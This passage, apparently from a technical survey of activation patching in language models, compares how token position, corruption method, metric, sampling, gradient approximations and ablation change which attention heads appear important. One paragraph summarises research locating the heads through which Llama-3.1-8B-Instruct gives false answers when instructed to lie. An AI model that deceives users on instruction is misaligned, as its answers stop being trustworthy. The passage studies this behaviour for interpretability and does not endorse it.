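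Rounding could also account for the gap between the last two rows of the table, which is 0.125, or two steps. In principle, replacing all 16 heads should have the same effect as replacing the whole attention output, because the output projection is linear and so the projection of an average equals the average of the projections. Another possible cause is the normalisation that Gemma 2 applies to each layer's attention output before adding it to the residual stream. If the experimenters patched the whole output after this normalisation but the heads before it, the averages would no longer match, since normalisation isn't linear. Bianco and Shiller don't explain the difference.

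Even with perfect precision, this experiment could show little about which heads matter. The model makes nearly the same choice for both kinds of prompt. When the prompt gave the intensity as a number, the model chose "2" in 99.2% of pain trials and 97.8% of pleasure trials, so a patch had hardly any difference to restore. A last-token patch in layer 14 of the model's 42 layers also leaves the sentence about pain or pleasure unchanged at the earlier tokens, where heads in the remaining 27 layers can read it again. Replacing the entire residual stream at the last token after layer 15 didn't change the margin at all. This suggests that the information deciding between "2" and "3" had not yet reached the last token, or that the averages were poor replacements for it.

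### A different position for each stage

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, the patch position depends on what each group of heads is thought to do. The prompt contains example triples of words that follow a rule, then ends after the second word of a new triple. Under the rule ABA, the third word repeats the first, as in "lamp, river, lamp", and under ABB it repeats the second.

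The study examines three groups of heads. Abstraction heads write at the third word of each example and represent how it relates to the other two. Induction heads write at the last token and carry the rule forward. Retrieval heads also write at the last token and fetch the word that the rule selects. Since position alone can't distinguish induction heads from retrieval heads, the experimenter uses two prompt pairs. One pair changes the rule but keeps the answer word, and the other keeps the rule but changes the answer.

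The experimenter copies head outputs from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one to test whether the heads already work when the model has seen few examples. The random-head control patches the same number of heads from outside the circuit at the same positions. The shuffled-token control takes the outputs from a prompt that follows the same rule but has entirely different words. If the induction heads merely carried the answer word, these outputs would carry the wrong word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 200 ABA prompts.

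| Patched into a one-example prompt | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.5 | 59.5 | 27.0 |
| Abstraction heads, at the example's third word | 19.5 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
| Induction heads, at the last token | 70.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| Induction heads, from a prompt with other words | 54.0 | 83.0 | 56.0 |
| Retrieval heads, at the last token | 67.0 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| All three groups | 87.5 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
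| Random heads | 9.0 | 66.5 | 30.0 |

Patching the abstraction heads helps a great deal in Llama and Qwen, even though neither patch is applied at the last token. In Llama, it raises accuracy by 22.5 points, compared with 7 for random heads. Experimenters who patched only the last token would have missed this effect. In Gemma, they would have missed little, because patching the abstraction heads adds only 3 points. The size of the effect missed by a last-token patch can therefore vary between models on the same task.

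The results of the shuffled-token control also differ by model. In Llama, patching in outputs from a prompt with different words works just as well, so the induction heads seem to carry the rule independently of the words. In Gemma and Qwen, it gives about 69% and 52% of the original improvement, so part of what these heads carry depends on the particular words.

The study also patches prompts with no examples, which have no third words and so no place to patch the abstraction heads. Copying seven induction and nine retrieval heads at the last token raises Gemma's accuracy from 1% to 56% on ABA and from 7.5% to 72.5% on ABB. Copying random heads instead gives 0.5% and 8.5%. The same two-word prompt can lead to either answer, depending on which rule the ten-example prompt followed. These last-token patches are good evidence that the later heads can apply a rule once they receive it, but they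 can't show how the model works out the rule from examples, because that happens at earlier tokens.

The experimenter patches each group of heads only at the token position where it is expected to act, so the measured effect would leave out anything a head contributes at other positions.

### Two tokens in LLaVA

An earlier study of a vision-language model, *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024), shows how much the chosen token can matter. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-7B two-option questions about images, such as whether a person looks happy or angry. The prompt ended with the label "Assistant:", and the model answered after it. For the corrupted run, they either replaced the image with one that differed in one respect, such as a goat instead of a puppy, or replaced both options in the question.

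They looked for "universal" heads, whose effect was at least two standard deviations above the average on all three datasets and with both kinds of corruption. They first patched heads at the word in the question that named the correct option. The largest average change in the logit difference was 0.016, and no head qualified. When they patched at "Assistant:" instead, patching some heads changed the logit difference by up to 0.4. The main text lists seven universal heads, but the appendix gives the number as six.

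The first experiment alone might have suggested that no single attention head in LLaVA matters much for these questions. The heads that matter write their output at the end of the prompt, after the model has processed the image and both options. At the word "happy" in "happy or angry", a head can't yet attend to "angry". In BLIP, an older vision-language model with separate attention layers for reading the image, patching at the correct option's word did reveal three universal heads. A position that works in one model may therefore be a poor choice in another.

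Golovanevsky and colleagues tried patching heads at "Assistant:" because they had first patched whole attention layers and MLPs at each token and found the largest effects there. Such a sweep takes much less compute than testing every head at every token. This mattered because each patching experiment on LLaVA took 90 to 96 hours on one graphics card.

### What a gap can mean

For head outputs in the final attention layer, last-token and all-token patches are equivalent, so a clear difference between their results suggests a mistake in the code. In earlier layers, the results can differ.

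Such a gap may arise because the component acts at an earlier token and later heads carry its result to the last token. For example, the duplicate token head L3H0 in GPT-2 small writes at the repeated name. If the experimenter can guess the earlier token, patching there alone should reproduce most of the effect of patching every token. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, tested this on an MLP layer. They told Llama 3.2 1B to answer exam questions as, for instance, a "good student" or a "bad student", so that the prompts differed in one word. Patching the first MLP layer at that word had nearly the same effect as patching it at every token. In later layers, patching at that word soon had little or no effect, whereas patching attention layers 9 to 11 at all tokens had large effects. This is consistent with attention carrying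 the information from that word to other tokens.

The experimenter may also have picked the wrong token for the question. In LLaVA, the relevant heads wrote at "Assistant:" rather than at the word for the correct option, which had seemed a natural place to look. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen3-4B chooses between short-term and long-term options. In layer 31, the model's internal states for the two preferences overlapped at the marker that ends the user's turn, but were clearly separate three tokens later, at the word "assistant". A patch at the marker could therefore miss the choice. The last token can also be the wrong place to patch. If the model begins its reply with "The answer is", it may not choose between the options until it has generated those words. Bianco and Shiller found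 that the direction separating pleasure from pain matched the answer logits most closely at the second-to-last token, with a correlation of about 0.985, compared with at most 0.861 at the last. They still patched the last token, partly because the earlier peak could be a product of their template, in which the second-to-last token is often the digit "3". A correlation doesn't show that the model uses the information at that position, but it would have been a good reason to patch there as well.

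A third possibility is that the information is spread over several tokens, none of which has much effect alone. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports patching single tokens in a model that makes predictions from tables of data. When the model predicted one value, patching the token for that value restored the clean prediction completely, and no other token had a noticeable effect. When it predicted 64 values at once, no single token restored much. The second result is limited evidence that the information was spread out, because the metric averaged over all 64 predictions and the clean and corrupted runs differed little to begin with. Showing that information is spread out requires patching groups of tokens and finding that a group restores much more than any of its members does alone.

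Patching a head only at the last token can also have a larger effect than patching it at all tokens. This happens when the head pushes the answer in opposite directions at different positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes the equivalent problem for methods that sum estimated effects over positions, where a component's large positive and negative effects can sum to nearly zero. Summing can also distort a ranking, because a component with small effects at many tokens can outrank one with a single large effect. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, cancellation between positions removed 7–13% of the total estimated effect, but the share could be much larger for an individual head.

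These cases are hard to tell apart from the last-token and all-token scores alone, so it helps to also patch every token except the last. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) uses this design on the residual stream, with prompts that ask for the sum of two numbers. It copies the residual stream at either the last token or all the other tokens from one prompt to another, and counts a success only if the model then gives the first prompt's answer. The same comparison works for a single head. Suppose patching its output at all tokens gives a recovery of 0.6 and patching it at the last token gives 0.05. If patching all the other tokens gives about 0.6, the head acts upstream. If that patch also gives only 0.05, the head's outputs at the last token and at earlier tokens have an effect only in combination.

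## How prompts, metrics, sampling and approximations move head rankings

Two sweeps that patch the same part of each head at the same tokens can still rank the heads differently if they corrupt the prompts differently, use different metrics, or sample different prompts, or if one runs every patch and the other only estimates the effects. If an output sweep and a pattern sweep also differ in one of these ways, that difference alone may explain why their rankings disagree.

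### Random noise or another name

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared two common ways of making a corrupted run for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They used 500 prompts and patched each head's output at all tokens. One method replaced the repeated name with the other name, as in the John and Mary pair. The other added strong Gaussian noise to the repeated name's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. The table shows how many heads in each class of the published circuit passed their two-standard-deviation rule when the metric was the probability of the correct name.

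| Class of head | Found with another name | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Noise also gave L0H10 a large negative score, which made it appear to work against the correct answer. This first-layer head signals the repeated name and helps on clean prompts, but under noise it largely stops attending to the name's first mention. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the earliest layers most, because heads there read the damaged embedding directly.

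The damage from noise also reaches later layers. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average weight of 0.58 on the correct name. Replacing the repeated name makes them attend to the other name instead, with the pattern otherwise intact. Noise splits their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads gives a recovery of 1.04 after name replacement but only 0.49 after noise. A head can therefore score poorly under noise because other parts of the model are still malfunctioning. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative but recommend replacing tokens wherever a suitable replacement exists.

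The choice of token to corrupt also affects which heads are found. Changing the repeated name missed most of the name movers, but when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the two names in the first clause instead, almost every combination of corruption method and metric found all three. Changing those names while keeping their positions shows where the model handles the names themselves, including in the name movers, which copy names.

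### Probability or logit difference

With name replacement, the probability metric missed one negative name mover, L11H10, which the logit difference detects. The correct name has an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. To count as detected, a negative head had to score below −0.027, which is two standard deviations (0.015 each) below the mean effect across all heads (0.003). L11H10 scored −0.022 and would have had to push the probability almost to zero to pass.

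Under noise, the correct name keeps a probability of 0.13, which leaves more room for negative effects. With Wang and colleagues' three-name prompts, it is only 0.0005, and the probability metric misses both negative name movers, while the logit difference still detects them. An output sweep scored in probabilities and a pattern sweep scored in logits could disagree about L11H10 for reasons unrelated to what they patch.

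Later evidence supports the general warning about corruption. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, extracted circuits from GPT-2 small at noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and their overlap varied most at around 0.2. A description of noise corruption is therefore incomplete without the amplitude.

Researchers have changed how they corrupt prompts more than how they measure the effects of patching. Most of the recent head studies described above corrupt a prompt with other meaningful text or images. But the persuasion study and Chowdhury and colleagues still measure probabilities, so heads that make the correct answer less likely may be hard to find in their sweeps.

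### How much the score depends on the prompts

Méloux and colleagues also measured how much scores vary when only the prompts change. They scored edges, the connections between components, so their figures don't apply directly to heads. In GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact effect of corrupting each edge on one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean.

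Variation of that size largely averages out with enough prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error is about 18% of the mean with 8 independent prompts and 5% with 100. An error of 5% matters only when the second head's score is close to the first's.

Circuits are more fragile than averages, because extracting one means keeping some edges and discarding the rest. Méloux and colleagues tested this with the bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new sample by picking prompts at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed. They made 100 datasets this way for each of three tasks in three models of up to about a billion parameters, and extracted a circuit from each dataset. The average Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72%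 of their edges.

The average was higher for newly generated datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799). Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than individual edges are to sampling noise. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because a new dataset also introduces sampling noise. The paraphrasing average also leaves out one of the three tasks.

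Changing the method can alter a circuit even more. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations on a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to give a later year than the one in the prompt. One configuration produced a circuit of 10 edges and another a circuit of 28, and the two shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet each circuit disagreed with the full model on only about 20% of prompts. On indirect object identification the overlaps were similarly low, but every circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the instability there is weak evidence about the model's mechanism.

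These results don't show that the highest-scoring head is unstable. A tiny change in score can move an edge near the cutoff into or out of a circuit, whereas an edge far above the cutoff will stay in. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit may have a stable core and a changing periphery, which their index would not reveal because it counts all edges equally. They recommend reporting overlap across at least 100 bootstrap datasets and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

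### Choosing heads and measuring them on different prompts

Sampling noise makes the top-ranked head's score on the sampled prompts too high on average. A head usually comes first both because it has a large effect and because those prompts happened to favour it.

Suppose no head has any effect, but each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score would then average about 0.13 among GPT-2 small's 144 heads and about 0.16 among Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads. This upward bias in the top score is usually smaller in real sweeps, because a head that does nothing on any prompt has almost no error. The bias matters most when several heads with real effects have similar scores near the top of the ranking.

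The remedy is to choose the head on one set of prompts and measure it on another. The vision-language study used separate prompts to find its groups of heads, set their size and report the results. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* ranks heads on 30 texts and remeasures the top ten on 60 others. The leading head scores 44% on both sets in the largest model, and 54% on the first set and 56% on the second in the smallest. In all three models the top five heads keep their order, and their scores change by at most 1.5 percentage points. The selection bias was evidently small there, probably because averaging over up to 2,048 tokens per text kept the noise low. It may be larger in a study with a few dozen short prompts.

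### A bootstrap for the lead over the next head

An experimenter can also bootstrap a head's lead over the next one, without running the model again for each new sample.

1. Divide the prompt pairs into two halves. Run the sweep on one half and note the leading head, $a$.
2. Run the sweep on the other half and save the patched logit difference for every head and every pair.
3. From the $n$ pairs in this second half, draw $n$ at random with replacement. Calculate each head's recovery $R_h$ on the drawn pairs, and then the lead

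$$L = R_a - \max_{h \ne a} R_h$$

4. Repeat step 3 several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the leads is an approximate confidence interval.

If the whole interval lies above zero, the lead is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. The procedure tends to understate head $a$'s lead slightly, because the maximum over the other heads in each draw favors heads that scored high by chance. For the recovery, summing the numerators and denominators over the drawn pairs before dividing is safer, because otherwise a single pair with a small gap between its two runs can dominate the average.

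Suppose the leading head recovers 0.60 and the next 0.45, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.4 across pairs. With 40 pairs, the confidence interval for the lead runs from about 0.03 to 0.27. With 8 pairs, it runs from about −0.13 to 0.43, so the same lead could easily be due to chance.

The units drawn at random must be independent. The TransformerLens notebook has only four independent pairs, too few for a useful interval. In the persuasion study, many prompt pairs share a question, so drawing whole questions, each with all its pairs, would be better.

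Each draw should also use the same pairs for every head. Some prompts give high scores to many heads at once, and comparing heads within the same draw removes this shared variation. Overlapping confidence intervals for two heads, such as those of Gemma's top two heads on the persuasion study's search task, therefore don't show that the difference between the heads is uncertain. The same method can compare output and pattern patching. The experimenter calculates the lead in each sweep on the same drawn pairs and obtains an interval for the difference between the two leads.

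### Effects that don't add up

*The Thinking Leakage* shows why dividing one head's effect by the sum of all heads' effects fails as a measure of its dominance. It studies Qwen3 models, which can write out long reasoning before answering or, when the prompt contains an empty reasoning section, answer directly. Further training in the direct mode moved the models' internal activations towards those of the reasoning mode. To find which heads carried this shift, the experimenters patched head outputs from the trained copy into the original model, one head at a time, and measured how much of the shift appeared three quarters of the way through the layers.

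| Model | Leading head | Its effect | Most negative effect of any head | Sum over all patched heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L18H19 | 0.44 | −0.08 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | L18H19 | 0.37 | −0.14 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | L19H13 | 0.54 | −0.35 | −0.4 |

This study counts layers and heads from one. An effect of 1 would reproduce the whole shift, so each sum would be 1 if effects were additive and these heads produced all of the shift. The leading head has a larger effect in the smallest model than in the largest, but its effect is −135% of the sum in the smallest and 18% in the largest.

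There are several reasons for this. When an early head acts through a later one, the sum counts their shared effect twice. Heads that oppose the shift lower the sum. The sum also includes hundreds of tiny scores, so a slight bias in all of them would change it considerably. In the largest model, the top three heads contribute 0.87 of the total of 2.5, and the other 861 patched heads average 0.002 each.

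The opposite error occurs when components produce their effect only together. Zhang and Nanda found this in GPT-2 XL, where patching 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers at once gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the separate effects. Qwen's two leading heads in the persuasion study were another example.

The 0.44 figure is still valid, since patching L18H19 alone reproduces 44% of the shift. But the other heads don't necessarily account for the remaining 56%, because another head may reproduce part of the same 44%. The figure also measures a shift in activations, not the accuracy of the model's answers.

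### Patching the top heads together

The experimenter can patch the highest-scoring head, then the top two together, then the top three, and plot the joint effect as the group grows. Unlike a sum of separate effects, each point on this curve comes from an actual patch, so it includes any overlap or cooperation among the heads.

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) used this method to study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives false answers when instructed to lie. They ran the model on true-or-false questions with an honest instruction, and replaced activations in its heads with their averages from runs with a lying instruction. They used 20 lying instructions, with up to 100 questions each. The score was the change in the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, divided by the difference before patching.

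Most heads had little or no effect when patched alone, and the few with large effects were mostly in layers 13 to 15. Yang and colleagues then patched the top heads together, in groups of 1 to 30. A handful of these heads produced most of the effect on the answer, while the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost none. In the lying runs, the direction that separates true from false statements turns progressively away from the corresponding direction in the honest runs in later layers. Patching the same groups of top heads reproduced this rotation. Yang and colleagues conclude that the rotation and the false answers have a common cause, not that the rotation produces the answers.

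These results point to a small group of heads rather than a single dominant head, which would produce a curve that is high at one head and rises little afterwards. To check whether the leading head is essential to the group, an experimenter can draw a second curve that starts with the second-ranked head. If this curve rises just as high, other heads can replace the leading head.

The comparison with random heads could be stricter. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they drew the random heads from the same layers as the top heads. If the important heads are concentrated in three layers, most heads drawn from the whole model will be in other layers, and the control tests the choice of layer as much as the choice of head. The paper also doesn't mention using separate prompts to rank the heads and to measure the groups, so the curve for the top heads may be somewhat too high. This bias is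 unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the random heads had almost no effect.

When a curve is built from single-head scores, two heads that work only in combination enter the group late or never, because each scores near zero alone.

### Estimating patches with gradients

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, avoids the many runs of a full sweep. It estimates all the effects at once by treating the model as linear near the corrupted run. For any activation $a$,

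$$\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}} \approx \left(a^{\mathrm{cl}} - a^{\mathrm{co}}\right) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{LD}}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{corrupted run}}$$

The gradient on the right measures how quickly the logit difference responds to a small change in $a$. The software calculates it for every activation in one backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients in training. Therefore, one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass cover every head, token and type of patch. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for patching every head at every token of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

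The approximation works reasonably well for head outputs, which are small changes to the residual stream, but badly for the whole residual stream. It is additive by construction, so the estimates for all the heads in a layer sum to the estimate for the layer, and the estimates for single tokens sum to the estimate for all tokens. It therefore can't reveal the cooperation or overlap that joint patching measures.

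A head's output is linear in the attention weights when the values are fixed, and in the values when the weights are fixed. For output, pattern and value patches, all of the linear approximation's error therefore arises after the head. Changes to queries or keys must first pass through the softmax, where a linear approximation can be very poor.

### Saturated attention and AtP\*

When a head attends to only two source tokens, its weight on one of them, $w$, is an S-shaped function of the difference between their scores, with slope $w(1 - w)$. Suppose the weight on "Mary" is 0.01 in the corrupted run and 0.99 after patching in the clean query. The score difference has risen by about 9.2, but the slope at the starting point is only 0.0099. The linear estimate of the change in weight is therefore 9.2 × 0.0099, or about 0.09, while the true change is 0.98. When the weight is this close to zero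 or one, the attention is saturated, so small changes in score have almost no effect on it.

If the head's weight goes from 0.5 to 0.99, the estimated change is about 1.15, while the true change is 0.49. Overestimates like this matter less than underestimates, because an actual patch will reveal them, whereas a head wrongly ranked near the bottom may never get an actual patch.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, correct this error in an improved method, which they call AtP\*. They combine the new query with the old keys, recompute the softmax exactly, and use the linear approximation only from that point on. In the default direction, the estimate for a query at token $i$ becomes

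$$\sum_j \left(A_{ij}^{\text{patched}} - A_{ij}^{\mathrm{co}}\right) \left.\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{LD}}{\partial A_{ij}}\right|_{\text{corrupted run}}$$

In the example, the change in weight is now exactly 0.98, and only the response of later layers is still approximate. For a key, the method adds up the changes at every destination token that can read it. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model. On a test prompt pair in Pythia-12B, an openly available language model, the original method ranked some important activations too low. Many of them were queries and keys whose patches changed attention a lot, and the correction fixed most of these errors.

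AtP\* also addresses cancellation between a head's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient puts the indirect part at −0.99, an error of only 10%, the estimate falls to 0.01. AtP\* therefore repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values.

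Taking absolute values hides whether a head helps or opposes the answer in the final score, and a head that helps on half the prompts and harms on the other half can rank highly even though its average effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues use the scores as a shortlist and run actual patches from the highest estimate downwards. They also patch random groups of the remaining activations to estimate how large any missed effect could be.

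### A check on 5,120 heads

*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution patching with actual patches in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads. The model had to complete abstract patterns of words, for example by giving the next item after AAABAAA. Both methods used a head's average clean output at the final token as the replacement and scored the head by the rise in the probability of the correct answer.

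| Agreement between estimated and actual effects | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of the effects | 0.983 |
| Spearman correlation of the ranks | 0.60 |
| Overlap of the top 20 heads | 95% |
| Overlap of the top 50 heads | 90% |
| Overlap of the top 150 heads | 91% |

The two correlations differ because a few heads with large effects can determine the Pearson correlation, whereas the Spearman correlation gives the order of the many weak heads as much influence as the order of the strong ones. Overlap matters most for finding candidates, and 19 of the top 20 heads were the same. But overlap ignores order within the group, so checking whether both methods put the same head first, or by the same margin, requires actually patching the shortlisted heads.

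Pinier and colleagues tested only head outputs, in one model and on one task, so their result is not evidence that the uncorrected formula works for queries and keys, where saturation occurs. Using that formula for both outputs and queries could suggest that a head matters through its output but not its query, when actual patches would show a large effect for both. Checking the queries of 20 heads shortlisted from the output sweep takes 20 patched runs per prompt pair.

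## Removing heads and moving their activations to other prompts

Output and pattern sweeps show which clean activations restore the answer in a corrupted run. A head can rank first in both sweeps and still be unnecessary, because the model may have other ways of reaching the same answer. To find out whether the model needs the head, the experimenter has to ablate it, replacing its output with zero, an average or a value from an unrelated prompt. A head can also restore an answer without carrying what its label describes, such as "the addition operation". To test the label, the experimenter moves the head's activation to a prompt with a different task.

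### Restoring an answer and destroying it

As in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, two heads, A and B, may work in parallel or in series.

| Arrangement | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Remove A alone from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel (either head is enough) | the answer returns | the answer survives |
| Serial (the model needs both) | the answer stays wrong | the model loses the answer |

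A patching sweep and an ablation sweep can therefore name different heads.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the serial case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Replacing either the head's or the neuron's clean output with its corrupted one breaks the completion. On the corrupted prompt, restoring the head's clean output does not repair the completion, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Restoring the neuron's clean output does, because it already includes the head's effect. For the same reason, a head late in a chain can have a recovery near 1 while depending entirely on earlier heads.

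Ablation also removes whatever the head does on both prompts, which let Wang and colleagues detect the previous token heads that patching between the John and Mary prompts can't reveal. The drawback is that ablation can also pick out heads that are necessary for producing "Mary" but play no part in choosing between "Mary" and "John".

### Backup heads and self-repair

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are an example of the parallel case. Wang and colleagues suspected that they arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might lead it to develop spare capacity. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

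One study compared two measures of each layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much a layer's output itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the experimenters replace the layer's output with one from another prompt and recompute the later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers may depend on the original output.

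In the paper's examples, later layers compensated for the ablation in two ways. An attention layer after the ablated one contributed more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together offset about 70% of the loss. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the compensation and the direct effect explained 92% of the variance.

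McGrath's team ablated whole layers, so their experiment doesn't show how the model compensates for the loss of one head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed individual heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of the model's training data. For many heads in later layers, the model partly repaired the loss at the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, but removing the head still caused a small but noticeable change in the logits.

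Even when later components only partly compensate for a removed head, they can change how ablation ranks the heads. Suppose head A directly adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and later components replace 70% of that when A is removed. Removing A lowers the difference by 0.6. Head B adds 0.8, but nothing compensates for its loss, so an ablation sweep ranks B above A. The 70% figure can't be used as a general correction, because it comes from whole layers in one model and the amount of compensation varies between components.

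### Repair or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that compensate for an ablated one were already responding to it before the ablation. The word "backup" suggests instead that they switch on when it fails. They studied four instruction-tuned models that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons account for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict.

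Instead of deleting these neurons' signal, the experimenters varied its strength, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ it has its value on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between. A component that switched on only after a failure would contribute a constant amount until the signal became weak, and then more. Ahmad and colleagues instead found that the contribution of a later component $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

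$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component contributes more as the signal weakens. Of 81 later directions that the neurons' signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91). On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, such a line fitted seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, and all seven slopes were negative.

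If this account is right, self-repair reduces patching scores as well as ablation scores. When a patch restores a head's signal in the corrupted run, components with negative slopes contribute less, which cancels part of the recovery. A head with a large direct effect could therefore show only a modest recovery if these components strongly counteract it.

The same framework shows why zero is a questionable replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matched false one. The midpoint is 4, so setting the activation to zero on the true statement corresponds to $\lambda = -4$. This reverses the signal that distinguishes the two statements and makes it four times as strong, rather than removing it. An average over many prompts is usually closer to the midpoint, but it can still correspond to a $\lambda$ far from 0 when the pair's two values are close together.

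Ahmad's evidence comes mainly from one task, and the researchers chose the candidate directions for their links to words about truth and falsehood. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) decomposes repair differently and shows that reduced opposition isn't always the larger part of it. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 came from remaining components that together contributed more than before, and the rest came from weaker suppression and the final normalisation. A constant negative slope is compatible with both reduced opposition and increased contribution, because a component that already helps a little and helps more after the loss also has such a slope.

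### Ablation and patching peaks in TabPFN

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* also applies both methods to single heads, in a model for tabular data. It studies the attention that moves information between columns, which has three heads in each of 18 layers. In the first task, the model predicts $a \cdot b + c$. The table shows the largest effect for each head number, in standard deviations.

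| Head number | Largest ablation effect | At layer | Largest patching effect | At layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 13 | 0.228 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 12 | 0.196 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0 | 0.228 | 6 |

The three heads look about equally important under patching, but head 2 looks far more important than the other two under ablation. Its ablation effect peaks at layer 0, and its patching effect peaks at layer 6.

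Each layer has its own weights, so head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2) and head 2 in layer 6 (L6H2) are different heads, though the study treats them as one head whose role varies with depth. Ablation picks out L0H2, while patching picks out L6H2. L0H2 may do the same work on the clean and corrupted tables, or supply one of several inputs that later layers need, which would explain why patching doesn't pick it out. Restoring L6H2 can change the prediction strongly, but removing it has at most about a fifth of the effect of removing L0H2, perhaps because other heads can replace it. The experiments don't test these explanations.

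Attention patterns would not have shown which head the model needs. The study uses entropy to measure how concentrated a head's attention is, scaled so that 0 means all the weight is on one source and 1 means the weight is spread evenly. L0H0 and L0H2 both score 0.22, so both attend selectively, but only L0H2 has a large ablation effect. L6H2 has the lowest entropy reported, 0.21, which agrees with the patching result but not with the ablation result.

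In a second task, the model had to predict the square of the sum of 50 numbers. The ablation effect of head 2 was largest at layer 16 (0.074), with a nearly equal peak at layer 0 (0.066). Patching was harder to interpret in this task because the largest effects of heads 1 and 2 moved the prediction away from the clean value. With only two artificial tasks, the study can't show which of these patterns are typical of the model.

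### Four tests of one head

Even a head that the model needs may not do what its label says. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four properties that researchers often treat as one:

1. Removing the head damages the behaviour.
2. A simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's activation.
3. Restoring the head's own activation in the same prompt repairs the damage.
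4. Moving the activation to another prompt transfers the computation that the first prompt requested.

The study tests the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. For each model and task, Quirke zeroed one head at a time at every token and selected five heads whose removal hurt performance on that task more than on the others.

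Clock-time questions were a promising case in Qwen. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats (natural-log units), compared with at most 0.486 on any other task. The leading head, L0H0, seemed to act while the model was reading the question. Quirke ablated this head, then restored its clean activation at only some tokens. Restoring it in the second half of the prompt undid 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer tokens undid 6%.

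L0H0 may signal to the rest of the model which operation to perform. If so, patching its activation from "What time is it 2 hours after 5:00?" into "What time is it 2 hours before 5:00?" should make the model favour 7:00 over 3:00. In the experiment, such patches from addition to subtraction raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, making it about 3.4 times as probable.

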